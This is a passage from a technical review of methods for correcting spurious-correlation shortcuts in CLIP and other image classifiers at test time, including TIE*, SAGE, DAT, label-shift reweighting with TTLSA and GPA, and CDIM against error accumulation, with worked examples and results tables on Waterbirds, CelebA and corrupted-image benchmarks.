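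These language models are old, and a current one would probably write better descriptions. But they would still be guesses based on the class names, because the language model doesn't examine CLIP or the image. It will therefore tend to list shortcuts that people already know about. A shortcut like the umbrella that made GPT-4o call sunny weather rainy would be harder to predict.

### Guessing which background an image has

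TIE*, a method by Lu, Chai and Wang, starts from prompts for the possible backgrounds, such as land and water. CLIP picks the prompt that fits the image best, and TIE* then shifts the image vector away from it:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\, x\cdot t_a, \qquad \hat x = x - \lambda\, t_{\hat a}$$

Here $t_a$ is the text vector of background $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the shift. TIE* uses CLIP's prediction of the background, which may be correct even when CLIP gets the bird wrong. If CLIP mistakes water for land, however, the shift moves the image further from "land" and leaves the influence of the water in place.

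A comparison in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang et al., 2026) shows how much such mistakes lower accuracy. It includes TIE, a version of the method that receives the true background of every test image. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

| CLIP model | Unadapted | TIE* | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.37 | 61.24 | 71.35 |
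| ViT-L/14 | 31.93 | 61.60 | 78.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.36 | 34.11 | 52.96 |

Guessing the background lowered the result by 10 to 19 points, which cancelled the whole benefit with ResNet-50. Only the TIE* column applies to a user who has unlabelled images.

### Choosing the wording that separates the classes

*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires no description of the shortcut. It tries 80 prompt templates on each image and keeps the one that separates the classes most, as measured by the similarity of the best-fitting class minus that of the worst-fitting class.

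With two classes, this amounts to choosing the template that makes CLIP most confident, so SAGE is roughly like TPT, except that it selects from a list of fixed prompts instead of adjusting one. Suppose one template puts "landbird" ahead by 0.02 for a gull in a forest, and another puts "waterbird" ahead by 0.01. SAGE picks the first and answers "landbird" with 88% confidence. Because the model doesn't change, this error can't affect later predictions, but SAGE has no protection against confident mistakes.

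Ye and colleagues argue that a prompt affected by a shortcut brings the class scores close together, so a large gap between them is a sign of a good prompt. This conflicts with their Theorem 1, in which a shortcut makes the wrong class more probable than the right one, so a strong shortcut can also produce a large gap. Their measurements on CelebA provide better support, since templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models tested.

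On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy averaged 36.7% over these five models with the standard prompt and 44.9% with SAGE. A template chosen at random gave 40.1%, so SAGE's selection of templates accounts for somewhat more than half of the gain. The effect varied by model. SAGE lowered ALIGN's worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 47.0%, and with ResNet-50 a random template outperformed SAGE by 4.5 points.

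### Reference images and retraining

Two methods from 2026 reach higher figures with the help of labelled images or further training. Density-aware translation (DAT) compares a test image with reference images from each group, such as waterbirds on land. It divides the similarity $s_g$ between the image and the group's description by a measure of how isolated the image is from the group's reference images:

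$$\tilde s_g = \frac{s_g}{(D_g+\varepsilon)^\lambda}$$

$D_g$ is larger when the image is far from its nearest neighbours in the group relative to the distances among the reference images. The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call DAT a zero-shot method because it doesn't change CLIP's parameters. But on Waterbirds it uses 56 labelled training images per group, including every training image of a waterbird on land. With $\lambda = 10$, these images may matter more than the text. If an image of a gull in a forest has a similarity of 0.26 to "landbird on land" and 0.24 to "waterbird on land", and $D_g$ is 1.05 and 1.00 respectively, then the landbird score drops to 0.16 and the waterbird score stays at 0.24. This example leaves out DAT's averaging of scores over backgrounds.

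With ViT-L/14, DAT raised worst-group accuracy from 31.93% to 83.33%. A variant, DAT*, which uses CLIP to predict the backgrounds of the reference images but still needs their class labels, reached 79.75%.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) introduces Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), which retrains the image encoder before use and so is not a test-time method. BAP pastes each cut-out object onto many backgrounds, averages the resulting image vectors, and trains the encoder to produce this average whatever the background. The idea is based on a measurement using CLIP ViT-B/16, in which the vectors of 300,000 composite images had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the sum of their object and background vectors. The result is also relevant to RoboShot, because subtracting backgrounds makes sense if they contribute roughly by addition. However,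 some of the similarity may come from a direction that all CLIP image vectors share.

BAP raised the zero-shot worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds from 51.3% to 72.1%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% comes from adding a classifier to the new encoder and training it on labelled Waterbirds images. Even the zero-shot figure benefits from similar training data, because BAP's training images combine birds and scenery from the same two collections as Waterbirds.

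### Comparing what the methods need

The table collects the Waterbirds results in percent, with ViT-L/14 where possible. "Before" means unadapted CLIP in the same paper.

| Method | CLIP model | What it needs | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegDebias | ViT-L/14 | segmenter, name of the object | 45.3 | 71.6 |
| *Think Twice* | ViT-H/14 | name of the object, recent images | 49.69 | 62.46 |
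| RoboShot | ViT-L/14 | language model | 27.3 | 45.2 |
| TIE* | ViT-L/14 | named backgrounds | 31.93 | 61.60 |
| SAGE | ViT-L/14 | list of templates | 27.6 | 47.8 |
| DAT* | ViT-L/14 | images with class labels | 31.93 | 79.75 |
| DAT | ViT-L/14 | images with class and background labels | 31.93 | 83.33 |
| BAP, zero-shot | ViT-B/16 | retraining on cut-out birds | 51.3 | 72.1 |

Unadapted ViT-L/14 scores from 27.3% to 45.3% in these papers, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Results for the same method also vary. Ye and colleagues measured 39.1% for TIE* with ViT-L/14, over 20 points below the figure in the table.

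Correcting images one by one keeps errors from accumulating and, unlike DeYO, benefits even the first image in a stream. The case for it is strongest when someone can say which object matters. SegDebias and *Think Twice* come closest to this situation, since a user who wants to classify birds can be expected to know that the bird matters. RoboShot and TIE* also require knowing what misleads CLIP, and their failures on ALIGN and ResNet-50 show that a correction can do harm even when errors don't reinforce themselves.

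### Attributes that cannot be cut out

Segmentation only works if the class and the shortcut occupy different parts of the image, which is partly true in CelebA. SegDebias keeps the hair and neutralises the face, where many of the cues to gender are, but hair length and style are also cues to gender, and these remain. An age classifier would be harder still to debias, because the same face shows both age and gender, so segmentation cannot separate them. Zaazou and Thomas likewise say that BAP would not work when the spurious feature is part of the object, as in CelebA.

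Text guidance doesn't have this problem because it removes a direction from the image vector rather than a region from the picture. With ViT-L/14 on CelebA, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to 82.6%, about as much as SegDebias did with a segmenter. But it lowered AltCLIP's from 79.7% to 77.2%. Changing only the prompt's wording can also have a large effect on this dataset. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a random template raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 80.4%.

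Removing a direction has a cost if the shortcut and the class point in similar directions. Let $d$ be the direction for blond hair and $g$ the direction for "woman", both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of $c$. An image with hair evidence $h$ and gender evidence $s$ has the vector $x = h\,d + s\,g$, and its score for blond hair changes as follows:

$$x\cdot d = h + c\,s \quad\longrightarrow\quad (1-c^2)\,h$$

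If $c = 0.5$, a blond man with $h = 0.3$ and $s = -0.8$ scores −0.10 before the correction, so the model misclassifies his hair as dark. The correction removes the gender evidence and a quarter of the hair evidence, which raises his score to 0.225 and makes the prediction right. If CLIP associates blond hair with women so closely that $c = 0.9$, the corrected score is only 0.057, and a slightly inaccurate description of gender could make it negative.

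## Label-shift adaptation: using a spurious correlation after estimating how it has changed

The methods described so far try to keep a spurious feature from influencing the prediction. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues argue in *Beyond Invariance* (2022, later published at NeurIPS) that this discards useful information. If most of the birds at a particular lake are waterbirds, the water is good evidence about a bird that is hard to see. The water misleads a model only when its relation to the birds differs from the one in the training data. Their method, test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA), estimates the new relation from unlabelled test images and corrects the predictions accordingly. They tested it on ordinary image and text classifiers, not on vision-language models.

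### The reweighting rule

Let $y$ be the class and $z$ the nuisance variable, which is the spurious feature recorded as a label. In Waterbirds, $z$ is the background, so there are four combinations of $y$ and $z$. TTLSA assumes that images of a given combination look the same in training and in use, while the frequencies of the combinations may change. With $s$ for the training data (the source) and $t$ for the test data (the target), this means

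$$p_t(x\mid y,z) = p_s(x\mid y,z), \qquad p_t(y,z) \neq p_s(y,z)$$

Waterbirds on land may become far more common, but they still look like the waterbirds on land in the training data. The older label-shift assumption is that classes can change in frequency while the images within each class keep the same distribution. This fails on Waterbirds because the typical waterbird picture changes when more of the birds stand on land.

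The rule follows from applying Bayes' theorem twice, first to the test data and then to the training data:

$$p_t(y,z\mid x) \propto p_s(x\mid y,z)\,p_t(y,z), \qquad p_s(x\mid y,z) = \frac{p_s(y,z\mid x)\,p_s(x)}{p_s(y,z)}$$

The factor $p_s(x)$ is the same for all four combinations, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves

$$p_t(y,z\mid x) \propto p_s(y,z\mid x)\,\frac{p_t(y,z)}{p_s(y,z)}$$

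TTLSA therefore needs a classifier that predicts both the bird and the background. TTLSA multiplies the probability of each of the four bird-background combinations by the ratio of that combination's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. For each bird class, it then adds the probabilities for the two backgrounds to get the probability of that class.

In an invented example, the two kinds of bird are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the test images. The weight is then 1/19 for matching pairs and 19 for mismatched pairs.

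| Combination | Model's probability | Weight | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.60 | 1/19 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.05 | 19 | 0.950 | 0.142 |
| Landbird on land | 0.05 | 1/19 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Landbird on water | 0.30 | 19 | 5.700 | 0.853 |

The probability of a waterbird falls from 65% to about 15%. If the test data had no correlation, with every combination at 25%, the same calculation would give 21%. Most of the change in this example therefore comes from dropping the old correlation, and only a little from using the new one.

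### Estimating the new frequencies

Nobody knows the test frequencies in advance, so Sun and colleagues estimate them with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure that alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the frequencies. Let $m$ stand for a combination of $y$ and $z$, and $\pi_m$ for its estimated frequency, which starts at the training value $p_s(m)$. For $N$ test images, the two steps are

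$$\text{E: } q_{n,m} = \frac{\pi_m\, p_s(m\mid x_n)/p_s(m)}{\sum_k \pi_k\, p_s(k\mid x_n)/p_s(k)} \qquad \text{M: } \pi_m \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_{n,m}$$

The E step reweights each prediction using the current frequencies, and the M step averages the results to get new frequencies.

Suppose that for 95% of the test images, the model makes either the prediction in the table or its mirror image, equally often. Each gives mismatching pairs a probability of 35%. The other 5% of images clearly show matching pairs. The estimated share of mismatching pairs then rises from 5% to 33%, 79%, 93% and 94% in the first four rounds, and settles at 94.5%.

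Like Tent, EM relies on the model's own predictions, but it uses them only to estimate a few frequencies for the whole batch. It can also move a prediction to the other class, whereas entropy minimisation would have increased the 65% for "waterbird" on the image in the table. Every local maximum of the likelihood that EM maximises is also a global maximum, so under mild conditions EM finds the single best solution. When there are many combinations, a Dirichlet prior keeps the estimates from becoming extreme, much as adding a few imaginary images of each combination would.

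Two steps during training prepare the classifier. Logit adjustment (LA) trains it as if all combinations were equally common, because a model that learned only the background would leave nothing useful to reweight. Calibration then uses labelled validation images to rescale the model's scores, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

### Coloured digits and chest X-rays

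Sun and colleagues first tested TTLSA on a version of ColoredMNIST with a small convolutional network. Colour and class agreed in 95% of the training images. The 21 test distributions ranged from complete agreement to complete disagreement. TTLSA estimated the frequencies from batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image of one class gets a higher score than one of the other class.

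The paper's curves show that an ordinary classifier got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Classifiers trained to ignore colour did about equally well whatever the correlation. TTLSA matched them where colour and class were unrelated and did better everywhere else, including where the correlation had reversed. With 512 images rather than 64, its performance came closer to that of a version given the true frequencies.

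The second test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with the patient's sex as the nuisance variable. A logistic regression classified vectors from an existing X-ray model. The correlation in training was again 95%, and each of the 21 test distributions had 512 images from patients not seen in training. Sex was a likely shortcut because it was easier to predict from the vectors (AUC 0.973) than effusion was (0.861). The curves had the same shape as for the digits, and TTLSA scored above the classifiers that ignore sex. With a ResNet-50 trained directly on the images, the methods ranked in the same order, but performance was lower.

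Both tests favour the method because their design ensured that images of a given combination looked the same in training and testing. Sun and colleagues created the different correlations by choosing images from a single collection or by colouring the digits themselves. The results show that the method works when its main assumption holds, but not how often it holds between real hospitals.

### Average accuracy and the worst group

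The paper also reports results on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and negation words are the shortcut. The "LA/TTLSA" column in the paper's main table combines the worst-group accuracy of the unadapted LA model with the average accuracy after adaptation, so the two figures are easy to mistake for one model's results. The supplement also gives the worst-group accuracy after adaptation, and the table below uses these figures, in percent. The averages come from models chosen separately for average accuracy.

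| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, LA | Worst group, TTLSA | Average, ordinary training | Average, TTLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.02 | 88.38 | 93.68 | 93.19 | 95.23 |
| CelebA | 80.83 | 84.72 | 51.25 | 95.93 | 95.55 |
| MultiNLI | 68.60 | 76.33 | 63.76 | 82.70 | 82.60 |
| CivilComments | 68.32 | 79.27 | 74.94 | 88.00 | 85.03 |

On CelebA, adaptation lowered accuracy for blond men from 84.72% to 51.25%. The method is working as intended, because blond men are rare in the test data too, and the correct frequencies make "not blond" the better guess for a man whose hair colour is unclear. Accuracy rose for people who are not blond, who are the majority. The correction is therefore unsuitable when the goal is high accuracy on the rare group.

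On Waterbirds, adaptation appears to help every group, which is hard to explain by reweighting alone. Making "waterbird" more likely for a given background should raise accuracy on waterbirds and lower it on landbirds, but on water backgrounds accuracy rose by 4.0 points for waterbirds and 5.3 for landbirds. The LA and TTLSA figures probably come from differently tuned models. If so, the five-point gain in the worst group is not due to adaptation alone. The benefit of using a correlation also can't be measured on Waterbirds, because bird type and background are unrelated in its test set.

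### What the method requires

TTLSA needs nuisance labels for the training images. Hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex, but nobody labels a shortcut they don't know about. Sun and colleagues replaced most of these labels with a classifier's predictions and report that accuracy "barely drops". This is true of Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy did not fall with only one in sixteen labels left, but worst-group accuracy fell from 84.72% to 77.22% on CelebA and from 79.27% to 66.64% on CivilComments. They kept all the labels in the validation data.

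The probabilities must also be calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM finds the true frequencies only if the classifier is fully calibrated and reasonably accurate. In the earlier example, if the model had given the same images a probability of 3% for mismatching pairs instead of 35%, that would be less than the 5% expected from the training data. EM would then count these images as evidence for matching pairs and push the estimated share of mismatching pairs towards zero, although the true share is 95%. So confident mistakes can make TTLSA, too, correct in the wrong direction. On CheXpert, leaving out calibration made the results worse and more variable, and opened a large gap between TTLSA and the version with the true frequencies.

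The number of test images matters most for rare combinations. If 5% of 64 images have a mismatching background, the estimate depends on about three images. The frequencies must also stay the same across the batch, so pooling images from two very different places to get a larger sample would violate this requirement.

The assumption about appearance is the hardest to check. If a new scanner made healthy lungs look slightly cloudy, EM would overestimate how common disease is and raise the probability of disease for many healthy patients. Sun and colleagues call this assumption a central weakness. The assumption is more plausible when $z$ records more properties, such as age and scanner type as well as sex, but each added property multiplies the number of combinations to estimate.

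Generalized Prevalence Adjustment (GPA), a later method, reduces this problem by estimating how common the disease is for given nuisance values, rather than estimating a table of all combinations. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues designed it to handle continuous variables such as age (*Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, 2024). GPA builds on *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023), which makes the same assumption about appearance but requires knowing how common the disease is at each new hospital.

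GPA's tests are harder than those on CheXpert because the training and test images come from different institutions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on one collection of chest X-rays, in which 4.9% were positive, and tested it on two others, in which 8.2% and 5.3% were positive. The nuisance variables were age, sex and the direction of the X-ray. According to the paper's charts, GPA had a higher F1 score than the other methods on both test collections, and it did as well or better on skin-cancer images from two clinics. This suggests that the assumption can hold well enough between hospitals to be useful. But the comparison did not include TTLSA, which can't use age without dividing it into groups. Nguyen and colleagues also say that GPA requires knowing all the relevant nuisance variables, and they leave open how many unlabelled images are enough.

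### Using the correlation or ignoring it

The case for ignoring spurious features is that their relation to the class can change without warning. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues, using Waterbirds as its example, that a model needs only the invariant features, such as the bird's shape, to generalise well when the proportions of the groups change. A prediction based on shape alone is equally reliable for waterbirds on land and on water, however many there are of each.

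A model that generalises well may still be less accurate than it could be. For the ambiguous bird in the first table, a classifier that ignores the background correlation assigns "waterbird" a probability of 21% everywhere. Where 95% of the backgrounds match, the correct probability is 65%, so this classifier would get most such images wrong. Doctors routinely use the same reasoning when they treat a positive test as weaker grounds for a diagnosis if the disease is rare among people like the patient.

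Sun and colleagues accept that invariance is sometimes the better choice. An invariant predictor is already optimal if the class and the nuisance variable affect separate parts of the image and are unrelated in the test data. Invariance is also safer when images arrive one at a time from unknown places, since there is no batch from which to estimate frequencies. People may also have reasons to exclude some information altogether. For example, a hospital might not want a patient's sex to influence a diagnosis, even if using it would make diagnoses more accurate on average. Sun and colleagues recognise this objection and say that any use of such information needs evidence that it benefits people.

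I think the choice depends mainly on which errors matter. TTLSA is designed to maximize accuracy over the whole test population, and it is the better method for that if its assumptions hold. But the CelebA result shows that it can make predictions worse for people who don't fit the correlation. Much of the work on spurious features is meant to protect these groups, and the unadapted LA model did that better on three of the four datasets.

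A method called Stable Feature Boosting (SFB) takes a position between the two sides. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes to learn a predictor from stable features such as shape, and then to use its predictions as pseudo-labels to find out what the unstable feature means in the new data. This needs no nuisance labels, unlike TTLSA. The pseudo-labels contain errors, but the method can correct for them. Let $\hat y$ be the pseudo-label, $u$ the unstable feature, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ the shares of correct pseudo-labels in classes 0 and 1. Then

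$$P(y=1\mid u) = \frac{P(\hat y=1\mid u)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

Suppose shape indicates the right class 75% of the time, and SFB draws each pseudo-label at random according to the resulting probability. The pseudo-labels are then right 62.5% of the time in each class. If 40% of the red digits receive the pseudo-label 1, the formula gives $(0.40+0.625-1)/0.25 = 0.10$, so only 10% of red digits belong to class 1. The pseudo-labels from shape therefore show that red indicates the other class 90% of the time, which makes it a stronger signal than shape.

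On synthetic data with these proportions, ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy, a method that ignores the unstable feature reached 74.9%, and SFB reached 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. The gain on real pictures was smaller. On the sketches in PACS, for example, adaptation raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%. The correction requires a calibrated stable predictor, and the proof also assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent within each class. Training such a predictor usually requires data from several environments. If the predictor relied on the background, its pseudo-labels for the new data would reflect that shortcut.

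### Label-shift correction for CLIP

Nobody appears to have applied TTLSA to a vision-language model. The nearest methods correct CLIP for class frequencies but not for a nuisance variable. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses EM to estimate how common each class is among the test images and reweights CLIP's predictions to match. *Ultra-Light Test-Time Adaptation for Vision–Language Models* (2025) also uses EM, and updates the class vectors along with the frequencies. *Bayesian Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a running average of earlier predictions to adjust how strongly each class vector counts towards each class.

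In the first table's example, the correction has to include the background because class frequencies alone don't change the prediction. Waterbirds and landbirds are equally common in both the training and the test data, so each class has a weight of 1 and the prediction stays at 65% waterbird.

In principle, CLIP could supply the necessary probabilities from four prompts, such as "a photo of a waterbird on land". But the rule divides by the training frequencies, which are unknown for CLIP. Han and colleagues face the same problem and assume that all classes were equally common. For combinations of bird and background, that assumption would mean that CLIP's training data included waterbirds on land as often as on water, leaving no correlation to correct. Calibration is also difficult, because it requires labelled images from the training distribution. A small labelled sample with known backgrounds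 could help with both problems, but the method would then no longer be zero-shot.

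## Adapting CLIP on a stream of images: how errors accumulate

Label-shift methods estimate a few label frequencies without changing the model. Most online methods change the model's parameters or store past images in a memory, so a wrong update can harm predictions on much later images. The evidence for this comes from both ordinary image classifiers and CLIP, and nearly all of it concerns artificially corrupted photographs.

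### How small errors add up

The two-cue model from the section on Waterbirds shows how errors accumulate. It gives the background more weight than the object, so it classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird with 62% confidence. With a step size of 0.1, one step of entropy minimisation on such an image widens the gap between the weights only from 0.50 to 0.52. After ten minority images in a row, the gap is about 0.78 and the confidence in the wrong class is 69%. The tenth step is about 40% larger than the first because the gradient grows with the gap at this stage. Resetting the model after each image returns the gap to 0.50.

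The model was wrong about these ten birds from the start, so its accuracy on them could not fall. The damage shows up on a more distinctive waterbird on land, with an object cue of 1.6 instead of 1. Its score is $1.6 - 1.5 = 0.1$, so the model classifies it correctly at first. After four updates on ordinary minority images the model gets it wrong, and after ten it answers "landbird" with 57% confidence. With resets, the answer would have stayed correct.

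Majority images don't narrow the gap between the two weights, because they raise both equally. If one image in twenty is a minority image, the gap still reaches 0.78, but after 200 images instead of ten.

### Collapse in ordinary classifiers

In the worst case, online adaptation ends in collapse, where the model assigns almost every image to a few classes. *Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) points out that giving every image the same arbitrary label is a trivial way to minimise entropy. According to *ClipTTA* (2025), errors in pseudo-labels are most dangerous when the original model is inaccurate or when the stream contains images of unknown classes.

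The DeYO paper, *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, reports a test in which severely damaged ImageNet images arrived one at a time. The model was a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its means and variances within each image, so unreliable batch statistics can't explain the results. Tent lowered accuracy on foggy images from 33.6% to 2.0% but raised it on pixelated images from 28.4% to 52.6%. Its average over 15 kinds of damage, which combines large gains with near-total failures, was 24.7%, compared with 30.6% for the unadapted model.

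SAR was an early attempt to prevent such failures. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), which introduced it, links collapse to images that produce large, noisy gradients. Selecting images by gradient size is impractical, so SAR leaves out those with high entropy, which tend to have large gradients. Some harmful images still pass, and SAR limits their effect by looking for parameters $\Theta$ around which entropy changes little:

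$$\min_{\Theta}\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} E(x;\Theta+\epsilon)$$

Here $E$ is the entropy of the prediction for image $x$, and $\epsilon$ is any change to the parameters up to size $\rho$. Minimising the worst-case entropy over these changes favours parameters where one bad update makes little difference. SAR also has a recovery scheme in case these two measures fail. A successor, SAR², adds a bank of class prototypes and regularises the model's features as well as its predictions (*Adapt in the Wild*, 2025).

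SAR only partly reduced the damage under fog, reaching 29.0% accuracy. When images of the same class arrived together, its accuracy on elastically distorted images fell to 6.6%, compared with 18.7% without adaptation.

The next table shows the fog results beside the same paper's worst-group results on Waterbirds, all in percent. The Waterbirds model was a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation.

| Method | Fog, one image at a time | Waterbirds, worst group |
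|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.6 | 64.90 |
| Tent | 2.0 | 54.14 |
| SAR | 29.0 | 53.41 |
| EATA | 40.2 | 52.38 |
| MEMO | 34.4 | 50.47 |
| DeYO | 20.7 ± 26.8 | 73.92 |

EATA did best under fog but lost more than 12 points in the worst group on Waterbirds. DeYO was the only method that improved the worst group, but under fog its spread across runs was larger than its mean, so it probably worked in some runs and collapsed in others. Resisting shortcuts and updating stably are therefore separate properties. A method can make small, stable updates that all push the model towards relying on the background, or it can select the right images and still make updates that ruin the model.

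*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "shortcut" for ways of lowering entropy without learning anything, such as inflating all the scores or predicting one dominant class. The word can also mean a spurious feature, such as a forest background, and preventing the first kind of shortcut doesn't stop a model from relying on the second.

### Confirmation bias in CLIP

*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (Kim, Hwang and Cho, 2026) describes how errors build up in CLIP. When noise or blur destroys visual detail, CLIP's image encoder moves the image towards a class description that is often wrong, and CLIP predicts that class with confidence. The paper calls this modality bias. Entropy minimisation then treats the prediction as its target and strengthens it, which is confirmation bias. Predictions concentrate on a few classes, and the model already favours those classes when it processes the next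 batch.

Their measurements of CLIP with Tent fit this description. On damaged ImageNet images, the model made most of its wrong predictions with over 95% confidence. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, it assigned about a quarter of all images to just one of the ten classes. Tent lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise from 37.9% to 15.4%, not far above random guessing, but raised it on out-of-focus images from 71.7% to 81.4%.

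The evidence for the later stages of the loop is better than that for its cause. Collapse doesn't require CLIP's link to language, though that link may make the problem worse. Entropy minimisation makes any model's errors more confident, and the ResNet that collapsed under fog had never been trained on text. In *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute CLIP's skewed predictions to unbalanced web pretraining data. They replace Shannon entropy with a more general form that has a separate setting for each class, estimated from the incoming images. The two explanations are compatible, and neither paper's main results decide between them.

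### How CDIM works

The method that Kim and colleagues propose, CDIM, intervenes at three points. It first adds a second opinion from DINO v2, a vision model trained on images without text. DINO v2 can't compare images with class names, so CDIM builds a DINO vector for each class from the current batch. If $v_i$ and $d_i$ are the CLIP and DINO vectors of image $i$, and $t_c$ is the text vector of class $c$, the class vector is

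$$\tilde t_c \propto \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} (v_i\cdot t_c)\, d_i$$

Each class vector is an average of the DINO vectors of all $B$ images, with more weight on images that CLIP scores as more similar to the class. CDIM compares each image's DINO vector with these class vectors and averages the resulting scores with CLIP's, without updating DINO v2.

The second part is a loss that discourages collapse:

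$$L = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} H(p_i) - H(\bar p)$$

The first term makes individual predictions more confident, as in Tent. The set $G$ leaves out the 5% of images in the batch with the weakest scores. The second term favours varied predictions, because $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch and its entropy is highest when all classes are equally common. If the model gives every image the same class with certainty, both terms are zero. With two classes, certain predictions divided equally between them give a loss of $-0.69$, so giving every image the same class no longer minimises the loss. CDIM takes one gradient step per batch and changes only the normalisation layers of CLIP's two encoders.

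Finally, CDIM keeps a running average $\bar\pi_c$ of how often it predicts each class and subtracts $\log\bar\pi_c$ from that class's score. In a task with ten classes, if a class receives 25% of the predictions, its score drops by about 0.92 relative to that of a class that receives 10%. This adjustment resembles the label-shift corrections in the previous section, except that CDIM assumes all classes are equally common in the test data.

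### What improved CDIM's accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested the methods on CLIP ViT-B/16 in two settings. In the first, they reset the model whenever the kind of damage changes. In the second, the model goes through all 15 kinds without a reset. The table gives accuracy in percent. BATCLIP is an earlier method that adapts both of CLIP's encoders.

| Dataset | Unadapted CLIP | BATCLIP, resets | BATCLIP, no resets | CDIM, resets | CDIM, no resets |
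|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 24.5 | 30.1 | 18.4 | 36.9 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 61.2 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.8 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 48.2 | 46.3 |

Without resets, BATCLIP lost 12 to 17 points and fell below unadapted CLIP on all three datasets, while CDIM lost at most 2.3 points. This is clear evidence that errors accumulate as CLIP adapts and that CDIM limits them.

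The same comparison isn't reliable for every method in the paper. Both procedures begin with Gaussian noise, before any reset could matter, so a method should score the same on it in both. BATCLIP and CDIM nearly do, but Tent scored 15.4% in one procedure and 37.3% in the other on CIFAR-10-C, so its settings must have differed.

CDIM's advantage also depends on the dataset. Without resets, EATA came within half a point of CDIM on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C, and CDIM was far ahead only on CIFAR-10-C, where it beat the next best method by 13 points.

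The ablations show which parts matter, starting from CLIP with Tent:

| Version | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 25.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Tent with DINO v2 | 28.7 | 63.1 | 40.0 |
| Tent with the class-frequency correction | 30.4 | 64.0 | 41.2 |
| New loss only | 33.8 | 76.9 | 45.2 |
| All three parts | 36.9 | 79.8 | 48.2 |

The new loss alone produced 73% to 84% of the total improvement. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the variety term to Tent's entropy raised accuracy from 61.9% to 74.4%, and leaving out the weakest 5% of images added another 2.5 points. When Kim and colleagues added each part to Tent separately, DINO v2 helped less than the class-frequency correction. In the full method, DINO v2 matters more. Removing it lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 2.0 points, while removing the correction lowers it by only 0.6 or 0.7. But the correction needs no second model and hardly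 any computation, whereas CDIM with DINO v2 takes about 2.4 times as long per batch as Tent. Replacing DINO v2 with any of four other vision models changed accuracy by at most one point.

Part of DINO's effect may come simply from averaging. If CLIP scores one of two classes 2 points higher than the other, it gives that class a probability of 88%. Averaging with a second set of scores that is equal for both classes halves the lead and lowers the probability to 73%. Predictions would become less overconfident even if the second model's scores contained no information about the image. Replacing DINO's scores with constants would separate this effect from that of real visual information.

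### CDIM and misleading backgrounds

Kim and colleagues tested CDIM on damaged images and on several datasets with natural changes of style or source. On ImageNet-Sketch, for example, it reached 50.1% accuracy, compared with 44.9% for unadapted CLIP. They did not test it on Waterbirds or report worst-group accuracy. There are reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to Waterbirds, but they are inferred from how the method works.

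CLIP's similarities determine DINO's class vectors, so the DINO classifier can rely on backgrounds as CLIP does. Suppose CLIP's scores follow the two-cue model, with weights of 1 for the object and 1.5 for the background, and a batch contains all four combinations of bird and background equally often. If DINO represents both cues equally strongly, its classifier has the same weights, ignoring the scaling of the vectors, and misclassifies the same minority images. If DINO's vectors varied twice as much with the bird as with the background, the weights would be 4 and 1.5, and the classifier would get those images right. DINO helps only if it represents the object more strongly than the background, which would have to be measured.

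The variety term could even favour the shortcut. In a test set with three landbirds for every waterbird, and half of each on water, a perfect and fully confident classifier predicts "landbird" 75% of the time, which gives a loss of $-0.56$. A classifier that uses only the background predicts each class half the time and is only 50% accurate, yet it reaches the lowest possible loss, $-0.69$. The class-frequency correction would also penalise the perfect classifier for predicting "landbird" so often. Unlike the correction in D²O, this correction is the same for every image in a batch, so it can't remove the influence of the trees.

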